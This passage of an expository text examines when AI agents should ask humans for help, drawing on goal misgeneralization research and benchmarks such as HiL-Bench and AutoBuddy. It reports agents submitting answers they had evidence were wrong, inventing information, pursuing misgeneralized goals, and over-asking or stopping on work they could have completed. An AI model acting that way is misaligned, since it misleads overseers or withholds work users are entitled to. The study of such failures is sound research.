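The trigger that used the image made the agent ask for help because of the coin. The other trigger made it ask near ledges, where the coin often happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, because the agent never needed to detect it to earn its reward.

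Confidence therefore can't reveal a wrong goal, and neither can a novelty detector that uses features with no trace of the coin. A novelty detector with its own features might, if it responds to individual objects and their positions. A failure predictor needs examples of this failure, which the training levels don't contain. Given examples from the new levels, it could work well, as the image-based trigger did, but a predictor that uses the agent's features would depend on substitutes such as ledges. A separate model that checks the agent's behaviour against its instructions, as Seligmann and colleagues suggested for robots, doesn't depend on the agent's features or confidence. Random spot checks don't either, but they take a lot of the human's time.

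Sometimes an agent's results show that it is failing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order. The agent received its latest reward as an input, so a trigger based on penalties could have fired after the first wrong visit or two, which is soon enough if early mistakes do little harm.

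### Missing information and missing skill

An agent can also fail on a familiar task, with the right goal and plenty of skill, because nobody told it something it needs to know. An experienced programmer can't guess which of two date formats a client prefers. In such cases the agent should ask a question and then carry on with the task itself. If p_A′ is its chance of failure once it has the answer, the two decisions are

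hand over the task when p_A − p_H > c / L
ask for a fact when p_A − p_A′ > c / L

A novelty detector doesn't help when a task looks ordinary but its instructions are incomplete. A competence estimate based on past results can also be misleading if the instructions for those earlier tasks were complete.

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) uses repeated failure as a sign that an agent playing Minecraft lacks knowledge. The agent asks a human for help after failing at the same sub-task more than three times. The missing knowledge may be a rule, such as that mining stone requires a pickaxe, or a strategy, such as digging down to find stone. With human help, the agent's success rate rose by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on hard ones. Waiting for repeated failures is reasonable in a game, where a failed attempt only wastes time, but not for a car approaching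 a flood, where the first failure could be dangerous.

### HiL-Bench

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents notice that they lack information. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that strong models could solve, then removed some of the instructions or made them confusing. Each task has three to five of these problems, called blockers. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, a task may ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

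The agent can ask a simulated human questions. Another language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the missing information if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. Many blockers become apparent only during the work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it could only read the task.

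The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, is an F1 score for questions. Its precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and its recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, both with all the information supplied and when it had to ask for missing information.

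| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 22% | 67% | 2% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 32% | 67% | 1% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 45% | 85% | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 58% | 69% | 9% | 30% |

GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested later, solved 27% of database tasks and 32% of software tasks when it had to ask. Its overall Ask-F1 of 53% was the highest of the ten models on the full leaderboard.

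The models made different mistakes. The two GPT models in the table asked fewer than two questions per task on average and missed most of the blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them were about a blocker. Noticing a problem did not always lead to a question. The researchers classified 20 of Opus's failed database attempts as pursuing the wrong objective or inventing information. In 8 of these, Opus had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway.

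Part of the collapse occurs because misses accumulate. A database task has about four blockers, and the agent must resolve them all. If Opus resolves each one independently with a probability of 61%, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to the 39% of tasks it solved. Under the same assumptions, raising recall from 61% to 80% would raise the chance of success in at least one of three attempts from 36% to 79%.

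Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 is a single number at the end of a long attempt, which makes it hard to learn from, so they rewarded its two parts separately. A question that targeted a blocker earned 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the model also earned the share of blockers it had found. On a task with four blockers, a successful question is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking pays whenever the chance of success, q, satisfies

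0.55q > 0.1(1 − q), or q > 15%

This reward sets a low price on the human's time. A developer whose experts are busy would want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

Training improved both precision and recall on new tasks, and the model solved more of them, though the reward did not depend on solving the task. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. The researchers see this as evidence of a general skill. But there were only 30 test tasks of each kind. The instructions for every task were also missing something, so the model could have improved partly by learning to always ask a few questions. The higher precision suggests it learned more than that, but tasks with complete instructions would be a better test.

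### Agents that ask too much

An agent's questions can be unnecessary even when they are about the task. *CONTRA* (2026) compares ways of deciding when a coding agent should ask. When the model decides for itself, it often fails to ask necessary questions. Another approach, a form of the agreement signal described earlier, is to ask whenever several sampled programs behave differently, but this produces many unnecessary questions. The paper's own method keeps only questions whose answers would change what the program does. For all four coding agents tested, it had the highest F1 of the methods compared.

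*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while the other models asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions from all models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about requirements the user had already stated.

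Asking the user a question can also hurt an agent's performance. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded when it worked from the original request alone.

Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, found much larger differences between models. Their agent works in a simulated company, where it reads an employee's messages and files, lists the tasks the employee owes and carries them out. They ran it with 17 language models on the same 120 tasks, three times each.

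| Model | Tasks found | Attempts that ended with the agent stopping to ask or reporting itself blocked | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 7.3% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 97% | 11.3% | 0.65 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 99% | 41.0% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 55.1% | 0.33 |

GPT-6.1-Sol found more of the tasks than any other model but came seventh overall, behind its predecessor, because it left so many unfinished. Most of the tasks it stopped on had a correct answer it could have reached. On three tasks involving a list of business risks, it asked for more material in every run, while Opus 5.5 completed all nine of its attempts perfectly. Across the models, many stops occurred in business systems, such as sales and finance software, when two requests on the same day concerned the same account. The models often treated these separate tasks as conflicting rules and asked which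 one applied.

However, the scoring probably exaggerates the harm of asking. Nobody answers the agent's question, and the agent gets no second attempt, so stopping to ask counts much like failing. In a real office, a colleague might reply within minutes. Even the five strongest models earned only 0.45 to 0.56 of the available credit per business task, which implies a risk of failure far above the 7% threshold. At that level of risk, asking would often be worthwhile if the answer helped. An answer would help a model that was unsure which rule applied, but not one that would edit the wrong records anyway.

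Every HiL-Bench task requires the model to ask questions, while no AutoBuddy task does. A model that always asks a few questions would do fairly well on HiL-Bench and badly on AutoBuddy, so neither benchmark alone can measure whether a model asks at the right times.

### The price of a question

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out when asking pays for a robot that has just failed and has to decide why. If it diagnoses the cause correctly, the matching repair costs 1 unit. If it gets the cause wrong, the total is 11, because it has to carry out the wrong repair, undo it and start again. With a probability p of a correct diagnosis, the expected cost of acting is

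act: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

Asking a human costs C. The answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost is

ask: C + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = C + 3 − 1.5p

Asking is cheaper when C + 3 − 1.5p < 11 − 10p, which rearranges to

p < (8 − C) / 8.5

The last two columns of the table show the formulas' results for a robot that correctly diagnoses 32% of its failures, about the rate that two of the tested models achieved on failed grasps.

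| Cost of a question | Ask if p is below | Expected cost of acting at p = 0.32 | Expected cost of asking at p = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| 10 | never | 7.8 | 12.5 |

If the penalty for asking is 8 or more, a robot never gains by asking, even if it is always wrong. A robot with a 32% chance of being right breaks even on asking when the penalty is about 5.3.

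This is the deferral rule again. In terms of the robot's chance of error, p_A = 1 − p, it becomes

ask when p_A > 0.059 + C / 8.5

The 0.059 corresponds to p_H, since 5 of every 85 informative answers are wrong. The extra penalty for a wrong repair is 10, but it is scaled down to 8.5 because the other 15% of answers give the robot no information.

Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to six open models that process images and text, and none adjusted to the penalty for asking. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, whether the penalty was 1 or 10. Llama asked only 19–29% of the time, even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was no help either. On failed grasps, Qwen always gave its confidence as 50 and Cosmos-Reason2 as 100. Some refusals to diagnose depended on the order of the options. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving "cannot be determined" from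 the end of the list to the beginning cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties, not the model's confidence.

Some of the failures came from missing sensor data. When an object slips out of the gripper, the cause may be a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface, and these look much the same on camera. A small classifier identified the cause with 99% accuracy from the robot's force sensors, but no classifier did better than 55% from images. Given a ten-line summary of the force data, four of the six models beat the 40% accuracy of always naming the most common cause.

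Besides acting or asking, the agent can consult another sensor before interrupting anyone. Pathak and Krishna set the cost of doing so at 0.5. With the force data, Qwen's accuracy rose from 31% to 51%, so consulting the sensor has an expected cost of 0.5 + 11 − 5.1 = 6.4. That is worse than asking when a question costs 3, but better than either asking or acting when a question costs 6.

The human's answer is useful only if the robot understands it. The four models tested this way were 70–81% accurate when they asked and the answer named the cause in the same words as the list of options. When the answers were rephrased as a person might say them, for example "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%, though two other models hardly changed. A developer who measures p_H by the human's accuracy alone may therefore overestimate the value of asking. The experiments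 used a simulated robot and about 35 test cases per type of failure. The models were also small, so larger ones may do better, though the formulas apply equally to them.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data from real use. It covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. The company's classification of why it stopped includes these common reasons:

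| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly all of these concern information, preferences or permission that the user has and the agent lacks. None involves the agent handing over a task because the user would do it better. A trigger for a coding agent therefore has to detect gaps in the agent's knowledge at least as much as gaps in its ability.

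A good trigger would make an agent ask more often on complex tasks, but this pattern is weak evidence of good judgement about individual questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude itself also classified the sessions and the reasons. Users' interruptions suggest that a human can catch some of what the agent's trigger misses. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, although experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

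Driverless car companies still don't disclose how often their cars ask for help, but staffing limits how much help the cars can receive. Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. It has roughly 70 human assistance agents on duty at any time. If they were never idle, they would supply about 11,760 hours of help a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average. A car could still ask several questions per trip if each took a few seconds to answer.
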